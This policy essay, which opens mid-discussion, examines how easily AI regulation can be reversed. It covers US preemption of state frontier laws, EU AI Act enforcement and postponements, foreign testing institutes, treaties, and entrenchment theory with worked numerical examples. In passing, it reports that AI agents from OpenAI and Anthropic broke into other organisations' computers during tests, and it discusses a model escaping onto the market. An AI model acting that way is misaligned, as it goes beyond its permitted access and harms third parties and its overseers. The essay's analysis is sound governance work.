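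The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than on other subjects. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of the frontier laws, but he wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, would accept a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Schruers said preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. They disagree mostly about how strict the national rule should be and whether states could go further.

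### The FRONTIER Act: a ceiling or a floor?

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft AI package that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had similar duties under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced those duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

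As written, the draft might have exposed developers to heavier penalties than the state laws did. Opponents were more concerned that it would limit what states could do. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to attack other state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that three years was a very long time in AI.

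On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers whose models exceed the computing threshold used in the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children and control over what they buy. But the three areas include most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require, and the word "new" could lead to lawsuits over whether laws already in force would still apply.

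On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats' midterm victory, Trahan proposed making the federal standard a minimum for states instead of a maximum. Her outline would displace weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. If the federal act required incident reports within five days, for example, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour deadline. Illinois could keep its yearly audits if the federal act required less.

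Other comparisons would be harder, such as when a state demands faster reports but allows more exceptions. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide whether such a law was "more protective" overall. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

A federal floor would make these protections more durable, because stricter state laws would remain in force even if federal enforcement weakened. Under a ceiling, developers' duties would depend on one federal statute and the agency that enforces it. A later president could leave that agency without staff or direction, and states could not fill the gap with their own rules until the ceiling expired or Congress changed it.

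But a floor is also harder to enact while Trump is president. He wants a minimal national standard and could veto anything stricter. Trahan would also have to reintroduce the bill in January. At the December debate, Schruers expected Congress to make some progress but doubted that the result would be comprehensive. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive bill would.

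## Can foreign and international rules make up for a national reversal?

American AI developers also sell their products abroad, where the president and Congress cannot repeal laws. The most important foreign law for them is the EU's AI Act, which is binding and covers the most advanced models. Other governments can test American models or agree on common rules.

### Which European duties apply to American developers?

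The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. These companies must document certain information for the authorities and for businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

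Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control
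- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model from theft

Biden's revoked reporting duty required companies only to tell the government about risks, while the EU's rules also require companies to reduce them. But the information goes to Brussels, so the EU's rules do not restore American officials' access to it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still obey the act and show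 its compliance in another way.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that, for the first year, the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to act in stages.

1. It sends a company a formal request for information, and can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself.
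3. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.
4. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers as the end of the grace period. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to about $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

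The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. The Commission later confirmed it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

Those incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models that are not yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If a court ruled that the act covers only models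 already on the market, the EU would have little power over a dangerous model until its developer put it on the market.

### Have companies changed their conduct outside Europe?

There is little public evidence that foreign and international rules have made up for a national reversal. In principle, a safety assessment made for Europe helps users everywhere, because a developer usually trains one model for all its markets. The code's safety chapter asks companies for a framework for managing severe risks, and several American developers have one. But leading companies had already promised such frameworks at an international summit in 2024, and California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026, so it is hard to say how much European law added.

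The summaries of training content are an easier test, since anyone can read them. In August 2026, a year after the duty began, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many were American. It could not fine them until that month, so compliance may improve.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. If the Commission publishes the answers, they could be the first direct evidence of changed conduct.

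Companies can also treat Europe separately. A chatbot can show a warning only to European users, and a developer can withhold a product from Europe altogether, as Meta did with one of its Llama models in 2024, mainly because of European data protection law. The act also does little for Americans harmed by how an employer or agency uses AI. A job applicant in Ohio rejected by a biased system has no claim under European law.

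### The EU postponed its own rules

The act also sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The table uses dates from Cooley and from The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

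| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state must have a "sandbox" where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
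| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU had not changed government in the way the United States had. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission when it proposed the act and when it proposed the delay. The 2024 European elections had moved the Parliament to the right, but the Omnibus also needed the approval of the member states' governments, which change at different times.

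For some systems the delay will be permanent. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that is on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer could keep selling an old design. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, said that hiring software released before December 2027, for example, might stay outside the law indefinitely. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted critics who expect companies to rush risky products to market to qualify for the exemption.

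The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that this had made compliance harder than expected. This is reasonable, because a company that follows an agreed standard can assume that it meets the law, and without one it has to guess what regulators will accept.

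But late standards do not fully explain the timing. In July 2025, when the standards were already behind schedule, the Commission publicly rejected calls for a pause, as TechInformed noted. Four months later, it proposed one. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported "intense pressure" from large technology companies and the US government, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, 2025). European companies also wanted changes, with complaints from industries including banking and energy, according to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025).

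Industry had better access to officials than its critics did. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. The Commission also skipped the usual impact assessments and consultations, according to a lawyer at Bird & Bird quoted by Euronews (2025). The meetings do not prove that industry influenced the Commission, but the process gave opponents of the delay fewer chances to object.

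American pressure explains less of the result than the headlines suggested. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Washington had objected strongly to the code of practice and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. Yet the EU kept the code, and the Commission began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The Omnibus even extended the AI Office's authority over products that companies build on their own models. The postponed duties fall on thousands of European businesses as well as American ones, so late standards and pressure from European industry probably mattered more.

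The new dates are fixed, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension. Still, anyone who had relied on the EU to regulate hiring software after an American reversal would have seen it postpone its rules by sixteen months.

### Can another country's institute do the testing?

The American testing centre has stopped publishing most of its model assessments, and the better-funded British AI Security Institute is the most obvious substitute. How well it can replace them depends on its access to each model.

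- It can download an open-weight model, such as China's GLM-5.2, without anyone's permission. The American centre's reports on such models are therefore the easiest to replace.
- It can pay for ordinary access to a closed model that is already on the market. But the developer's safeguards may hide what the model could do if someone got around them.
- To find dangers before release, it needs early access, enough time, and preferably a version with the safeguards switched off. Only the developer can provide these.

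Access to models before release is the most useful kind, but also the least secure. British access to American models is voluntary, and the US government could probably block it with the export controls it used against Anthropic. Foreign institutes also have no guaranteed place among the "trusted partners" who can get early access under Trump's order on testing.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it, but critics doubt that the office has the capacity to check what developers tell it. In November, research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still relied on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reported.

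Voluntary offers have filled some of the gap. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

Foreign testers can give the American public information that its own government withholds, if their agreements with developers let them publish it. They are less useful to American officials who need tests based on secret intelligence, and they cannot delay a release in the United States. A foreign government may also keep its results secret, for the same security reasons that the U.S. government gives.

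### What did the summits and the treaty bind anyone to do?

The first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration that the United States and China signed. The declaration recognised that AI could threaten human rights, privacy and fairness, and could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. It did not require countries to pass laws or companies to test their models.

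Siddiqui and colleagues noted that China stayed out of the governments' joint statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined a separate set of company pledges. Sixteen companies initially promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No one could enforce the promise. It may have mattered longest as a model for later law, since both California and the EU's code now call for similar frameworks.

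The American reversal was visible at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The United Kingdom's Labour government also refused, though it had kept its own testing institute, so a refusal did not always mean hostility to AI safety. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the statement was not binding.

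The organisers had already changed the name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit, and the next meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. It gave more attention to economic development and access to AI, and its declaration was also voluntary. The summits continued after the change of government in Washington, but safety, their original purpose, became less prominent.

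The network of AI safety institutes changed in the same way. The American institute hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other members including the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but none can use the network to demand a developer's model. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" made the name acceptable to an American administration that disliked the word, and members could carry on with their technical work.

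The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the UK, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

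Signing a treaty does not oblige a country to carry it out. The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council members, and it had none when Trump returned to office. Biden had signed it without obtaining the Senate's consent, so Trump could leave it unratified and did not have to withdraw.

Even after ratification, each government would largely decide what the convention requires of companies. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Countries can also exempt activities that protect national security, a category that now covers much of American policy on advanced models.

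Several governments want a stronger international body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 20 other countries had signed a proposal from Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU supported it despite American opposition. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. After the Democrats' midterm victory, von der Leyen said that working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules, though she expected it to take time. But Congress cannot join an international body on the president's behalf, so such an agreement would probably have to exclude the United States or wait for a president who wanted it.

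### Consent at home and retaliation from Washington

Americans cannot vote out the European officials who write and enforce the AI Act. If a developer changes a model worldwide to comply with the Act, American users are subject to a decision that their own government may have rejected. Trump's administration describes European digital rules as discrimination against American companies, and its testing centre is officially tasked with opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome.

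The usual reply is that every country may set conditions for selling in its own market. American export controls also bind foreign companies whose employees can't vote in the United States. A developer that dislikes the EU's terms can leave that market or build a separate product for it, and Congress can still pass whatever law it wants at home. This reply answers the objection to Europe's legal authority, but only partly answers the one about democratic consent. Leaving a market as large as Europe would be very expensive, so a company may apply European rules everywhere even if no American legislature would have adopted them.

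US retaliation is a more practical problem. The US mission to the EU lobbied against the code of practice, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital laws, as Verdict reported. Tariffs would hit European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments could then press the Commission to be lenient. The Commission has so far kept questioning American developers despite these threats, and Virkkunen, its technology chief, has promised to continue enforcing the rules. But questioning developers is the least risky of its new powers, and a large fine or a ban on an American model would give Washington a much stronger reason to retaliate.

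## Is easy reversal a strength or a weakness?

If a government makes its AI policy hard to repeal, later voters have to live under rules they might have rejected. This is a milder form of the democratic objection to European rules. But if rules disappear with every change of government, companies have little reason to plan around them.

### The case for being able to change course

The simplest argument for easy reversal is that elections matter less if the winners cannot change policy. Trump was keeping a campaign promise when he revoked Biden's AI order, whatever the order's merits.

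Early rules are also likely to contain mistakes. South Korea's ministry, for example, was discussing a replacement for its computing threshold within months of the law taking effect. If a legislature had fixed such a threshold for ten years, regulators would have had to keep applying a number that was only a guess.

Option value is the value of being able to change a decision after learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to a wilderness that a developer could build on but never restore. They showed that if people will later learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, even for a decision-maker who does not mind taking risks.

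An example with invented numbers shows where the extra value comes from. Building on the land is worth 4 per period. Preserving it has a 0.35 probability of being worth 10 per period and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 3.5.

1. Building at once yields 4 + 4 = 8 over two periods.
2. If nobody learns anything, waiting one period and then building yields 3.5 + 4 = 7.5, so it is better to build at once.
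3. If the land's true value becomes known after the first period, the owner can preserve it when it turns out to be valuable and build when it does not. The second period is then worth 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 4 = 6.1, and waiting yields 9.6 in total.

The difference between 9.6 and 7.5 is what the chance to learn is worth to someone who waits.

Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, whether that is regulating AI early or waiting. It supports early adoption of a rule requiring safety tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a legislature can repeal the rule but the developer cannot recall the published copies. It supports waiting if the rule itself would do lasting damage, for example by driving small developers out of business.

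### The case for rules that last

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that cannot recover the cost of an investment has a reason to wait for more information before investing. If a rule might soon disappear, companies may therefore put off the spending needed to comply with it.

Suppose a law requires a testing system that costs a developer $12 million to build. While the law is in force, the system saves the developer $4 million a year in penalties and lost contracts. If the law is certain to last four years, the system saves $16 million and is worth building. Now suppose there is an election after two years, and a 50 per cent chance that the winner repeals the law. The expected saving falls to $12 million ($8 million for the first two years plus half of $8 million for the next two), so the developer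 only breaks even. If repeal is more likely than that, accepting the penalties and lost contracts is cheaper than building the system.

A government may also break its word without losing an election. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why a government may not later want to carry out the policy that is best to announce today. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but if people build there anyway, it will want to protect their houses with dams. People expect this, so they build. Limiting policymakers' discretion can therefore improve the outcome, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains.

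The same commitment problem could arise with AI. A government might announce that it will block any model that fails a safety test. But once a developer has spent billions of dollars on a model, and a foreign rival is close behind, officials will be tempted to allow its release even if it fails. A developer that expects this has less reason to make the model safe.

American wind power shows how much an unreliable policy can affect investment. Congress created a tax credit for wind farms in 1992, then let it lapse in 1999, 2001 and 2003, renewing it each time. In the year after each lapse, developers installed over 70 per cent less new capacity than in the year before. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the credit was a subsidy, which companies want to keep, while many would welcome the repeal of a regulation.

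The commitment problem also depends on how much companies have to spend to comply. Biden's reporting duty cost so little that uncertainty about its future was unlikely to change anyone's plans. Such uncertainty would matter much more for a rule that required secure data centres or years of testing.

Temporary repeal can also have permanent effects. If a government drops a security rule for four years and thieves steal a model's weights during that time, restoring the rule will not undo the theft. A later government also cannot easily reconstruct incidents that nobody recorded, or rebuild a specialist team that took years to assemble.

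### How can a government bind its successors?

Entrenchment means making a measure hard for later governments to change. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, illustrate it with a ban on bicycles in a park. Suppose the legislature adds a clause requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority could repeal that clause by an ordinary vote and then lift the ban. To prevent this, the legislature has to apply the two-thirds requirement to the clause as well as the ban.

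American courts do not accept clauses that stop later legislatures from changing a law. In 1879, the Supreme Court refused to enforce an Ohio law that had "permanently established" a town as the seat of its county. Posner and Vermeule think that legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors, within constitutional limits. They argue that a government that can make firm commitments can borrow more cheaply, take disputes off the agenda and let people plan.

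They also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date. A sunset clause prevents a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, just as an entrenching clause prevents it from repealing one by an ordinary vote. In practice, though, a later majority that wants to keep an expiring law can pass it again, while a majority that wants to repeal an entrenched law may have no way to do so.

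The courts' ban matters less than it seems, because politicians have other ways to make their policies last. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls these methods functional entrenchment and describes three. Politicians can adopt policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or move decisions to an institution that will protect the policy. Franklin Roosevelt designed the US pension system, Social Security, so that its beneficiaries would defend it. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republicans used labour law to weaken unions that supported Democrats.

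As these examples suggest, people can use the same methods for good or bad ends. Levinson and Sachs argue that this is equally true of formal entrenchment, so the legal form of a protection is little guide to whether it is legitimate. Formal entrenchment is at least easy to see, but it is much harder to tell whether a policy that creates supporters is an attempt to bind future governments or just a popular policy.

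Climate lawyers have considered these methods in detail. Richard Lazarus proposed in 2009 that a federal climate law should include tradable emission permits, so that companies that bought them would want the law to last. He also suggested linking the law to a treaty and protecting the officials in charge of it from short-term pressure. Congress never passed such a law.

An AI law could create supporters in a similar way. If it required yearly audits, as Illinois will, auditors would have a reason to defend it. But they would have the same reason if the audits were useless, so this kind of support protects good and bad rules equally.

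### A worked example

How durable a rule should be depends on how likely it is to be right and on who takes office next. Suppose a new AI rule is worth +10 per presidential term if it is right and −8 if it is wrong, and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Its average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 per term. Suppose also that by the end of the first term, everyone can see whether the rule is right.

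| Arrangement | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is locked for both terms | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| It is reversible, and the successor repeals it only if it is wrong | 2.8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 8.8 |
| It is reversible, and the successor always repeals it | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Let *e* be the chance that the successor follows the evidence, and assume that any other successor always repeals the rule. A reversible rule is then worth 2.8 + 6*e* on average, which is more than the locked rule's 5.6 only if *e* is above about 47 per cent.

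The required chance rises quickly as the government becomes more confident in the rule.

| Chance that the rule is right | Average value per term | Chance of an evidence-led successor needed to favour reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 47% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 73% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 91% |

A government should therefore be most willing to lock in the rules it is most confident in and leave its guesses easy to change. It can even make sense to try a rule that will probably fail. On average, a rule with a 40 per cent chance of being right loses 0.8 in its first term but gains 4 in the second, if it is reversible and the successor is certain to follow the evidence.

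The model omits several things, most of which make reversibility less attractive.

- Successors make mistakes. If an evidence-led successor misjudges the rule more than about 35 per cent of the time, even that successor does worse than the lock.
- Companies may not invest in complying with a rule they expect to lose. If this reduces the first term's value by 1, the required chance rises from 47 to 63 per cent.
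- A rule faces more than one handover. Over three terms, if each successor is chosen independently and nobody restores a repealed rule, the required chance rises to about 59 per cent.

The model also omits considerations that favour reversibility. Locked rules discourage governments from experimenting, and a government that can lock in a good rule can also lock in one that serves only its friends. The model assumes that a wrong rule does the same harm in every term, although the harm could grow as the technology changes.

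Average values are a poor guide if one outcome is catastrophic. A rule that prevents a small chance of a disaster may look useless for years, so even a careful successor could repeal it for lack of evidence that it works. Someone who fears AI disasters will want more durability than the table suggests, while someone who thinks they are very unlikely will want less.

Real successors also have more than two choices. The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order, as the successor who always repeals would. But it kept much of his memorandum on agencies' use of AI, which is closer to what the selective successor would do, perhaps because only the order was a prominent political target. If so, *e* depends on the measure as well as on the president, and a government can raise *e* by keeping useful, uncontroversial duties out of its most partisan documents.

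### When durable procedures help the wrong successor

The worked example assumes that the worst a successor government can do is repeal a good rule. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers the danger that an illiberal successor will instead keep the procedures and learn to exploit them. Its argument concerns governments' own use of AI, not rules for companies.

An AI system's answers can be wrong in ways that are hard to see, so an agency needs procedures for checking them against the law, including fixed criteria, written reasons and records of each decision. The agency standardises these checks to make them fair and efficient, which also lets officials predict fairly well what will pass. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what reviewers flag the "alignment surface".

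Now suppose a new leader wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law.

1. In a traditional agency, the leader has to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively. Some may refuse, and others may talk to journalists.
2. In an agency that relies on AI-assisted review, the leader's staff can draft an action, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does.
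3. If the criteria are the same across the agency, a version that works in one office will probably work in others.

Peterson formally models the chance that such a leader escapes democratic limits as F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where F₀ is the chance that openly illegal actions succeed and μ measures how easily the leader can find harmful actions that pass review. In the basic version, μ = μ₀ + ηxs, where x is the share of official decisions that go through the system, s is how standardised the review is, μ₀ is the weakness that would exist anyway, and η is smaller when safeguards are stronger.

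Standardisation therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces F₀, because good records expose open lawbreaking, but it increases μ. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where μ₀ = 0, η = 1 and x = 0.5.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
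| 0.9 | 5% | 36% | 39% |

Moderate standardisation is safest in this example. With more standardisation, better records deter little additional open abuse, but more predictable criteria still make the system easier to exploit.

In a more detailed version of Peterson's model, records that help outside overseers reduce the risk or leave it unchanged, and only the predictability that helps insiders increases it. Peterson does not conclude that agencies should keep fewer records. As safeguards, Peterson suggests limiting how many versions an official can submit, using reviewers who are independent of the people carrying out the policy, and ensuring that courts or appeal bodies can quickly reverse a harmful action.

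Such safeguards usually take longer to build than the AI systems. A government under pressure to cut costs may expand its use of AI first and plan to add protections later. Once agencies depend on the systems, even a well-meaning successor may find them too expensive to rebuild and settle for partial repairs.

The argument is theoretical, and Peterson offers no data to test it. Some results follow directly from the assumptions, especially that standardisation makes abuse easier to repeat and that its benefits for oversight diminish. Peterson accepts that the effect could disappear if clearer rules removed enough of the legal grey areas that a leader might exploit. Researchers could test the prediction that, after a change of leader, agencies with more standardised AI review will take more actions that pass every check but remain publicly contested.

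The danger also depends on the leader wanting to appear lawful. An American president who did not care about that could have the budget office withdraw its AI memorandum instead of exploiting its procedures. But the current memorandum has the kind of weakness Peterson describes, because its independent reviewers can work for the same agency as the system's developers, under the same political leadership.

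### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

A sunset clause forces a legislature to reconsider a law, but it also helps the law's opponents, who can end the law by blocking its renewal. In a deadlocked Congress, a useful AI rule could expire even if most members supported it. The lapses in the wind tax credit show how much harm such an expiration can do.

A sunset clause can also make a policy last. Congress passed tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 that were due to expire in 2010, which made them look cheaper and helped them pass. According to Levinson and Sachs, the cuts' designers expected voters and donors to fight for an extension. Congress extended the cuts in 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

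A review clause keeps the rule in force while requiring someone to examine the evidence, so it suits rules that are probably right but need adjusting. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a well-studied example. It requires a scientific assessment at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without each country ratifying the change. The original treaty required a 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals. By 1992 the parties had agreed that developed countries would end production of them by 1996.

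The treaty also slowed climate change, because many of these chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that it had already prevented far more warming than the first round of cuts under the Kyoto climate treaty would. It succeeded partly because of its reviews, but also because only a small number of companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. AI developers have no comparable substitute for their most capable models.

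Legislatures can also put a rule's purpose in a statute and let a regulator set the numbers. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and to review them every five years. The agency reduced its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In 2011 it estimated, using models, that the act's 1990 amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020, though that figure covers many measures besides these limits.

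An AI statute could similarly require tests for any model that might seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and let a regulator decide how to identify such models. The regulator could then replace a computing threshold without waiting for the legislature. But a hostile government could set the threshold so high that it covered nobody. The Clean Air Act makes it harder to weaken pollution limits in this way because it defines their purpose, and people can sue if the agency ignores that purpose. Even so, the second Trump administration asked a court in November 2025 to strike down the 2024 limit on particle pollution.

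### Protected money and independent commissions

One way to protect a regulator from budget cuts is to charge the companies it oversees, as New York will do for its new AI office. In the best-studied example, drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, under presidents of both parties.

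The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The expiry date has probably helped, because it lets the agency and the companies renegotiate the terms while both sides want the programme to continue.

But the agency also accepted deadlines in return for the money. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often than other drugs. An AI regulator that relied on fees might also come under pressure to finish its tests quickly.

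Funding from outside Congress's budget, such as fees, protects a regulator from Congress better than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it does not need a yearly budget from Congress. But in February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

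Independent commissions are the traditional American answer to this problem. Congress gave their members fixed terms and allowed the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. But in March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overturned a 1935 precedent.

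The majority's reasoning is a constitutional version of the argument for reversibility. The constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it. In the majority's view, a president who cannot dismiss those officials cannot fairly be held responsible for them. The three dissenting justices found the history much less clear than the majority did and thought the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

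The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. Congress could still create an AI commission, but its members would probably have no protection from dismissal if the commission wrote binding rules or sued companies.

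On the same day, the Court ruled in favour of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. On either reading, the decision would offer little help to a new AI commission, which would have no such history.

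Congress can still limit a commission through its procedures. It could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for each decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose an AI commission had five members, with at most three from one party, and needed four votes to act. The president's party could not repeal the commission's existing rules without the vote of at least one member from outside the party.

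But the president could dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty, so that the commission could not act. Its rules would still legally apply, but nobody could update them, and enforcement would stop if it also needed a vote. The four-vote requirement would protect the rules from repeal much better than from neglect. It could also prevent the commission from responding quickly to a new danger.

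A commission that only gives advice might have a stronger legal position. The Court noted that some offices Congress creates do not involve executive power, but did not say which. The president might therefore be unable to dismiss at will the members of an AI body that only assessed models and published non-binding findings. This is uncertain until a court decides such a case.

Britain's Climate Change Committee shows that an advisory body can be influential. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, the committee recommends a limit on national emissions for each five-year period and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government can set a different limit, but it has to explain why. In a 2021 study, Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan found that politicians from different parties used the committee's analysis in parliamentary debates. The act survived the changes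 of government in 2010 and 2024, and in 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the act's 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero.

British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, although the move away from coal began long before the act. The committee's influence also depends on politicians accepting its purpose. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.
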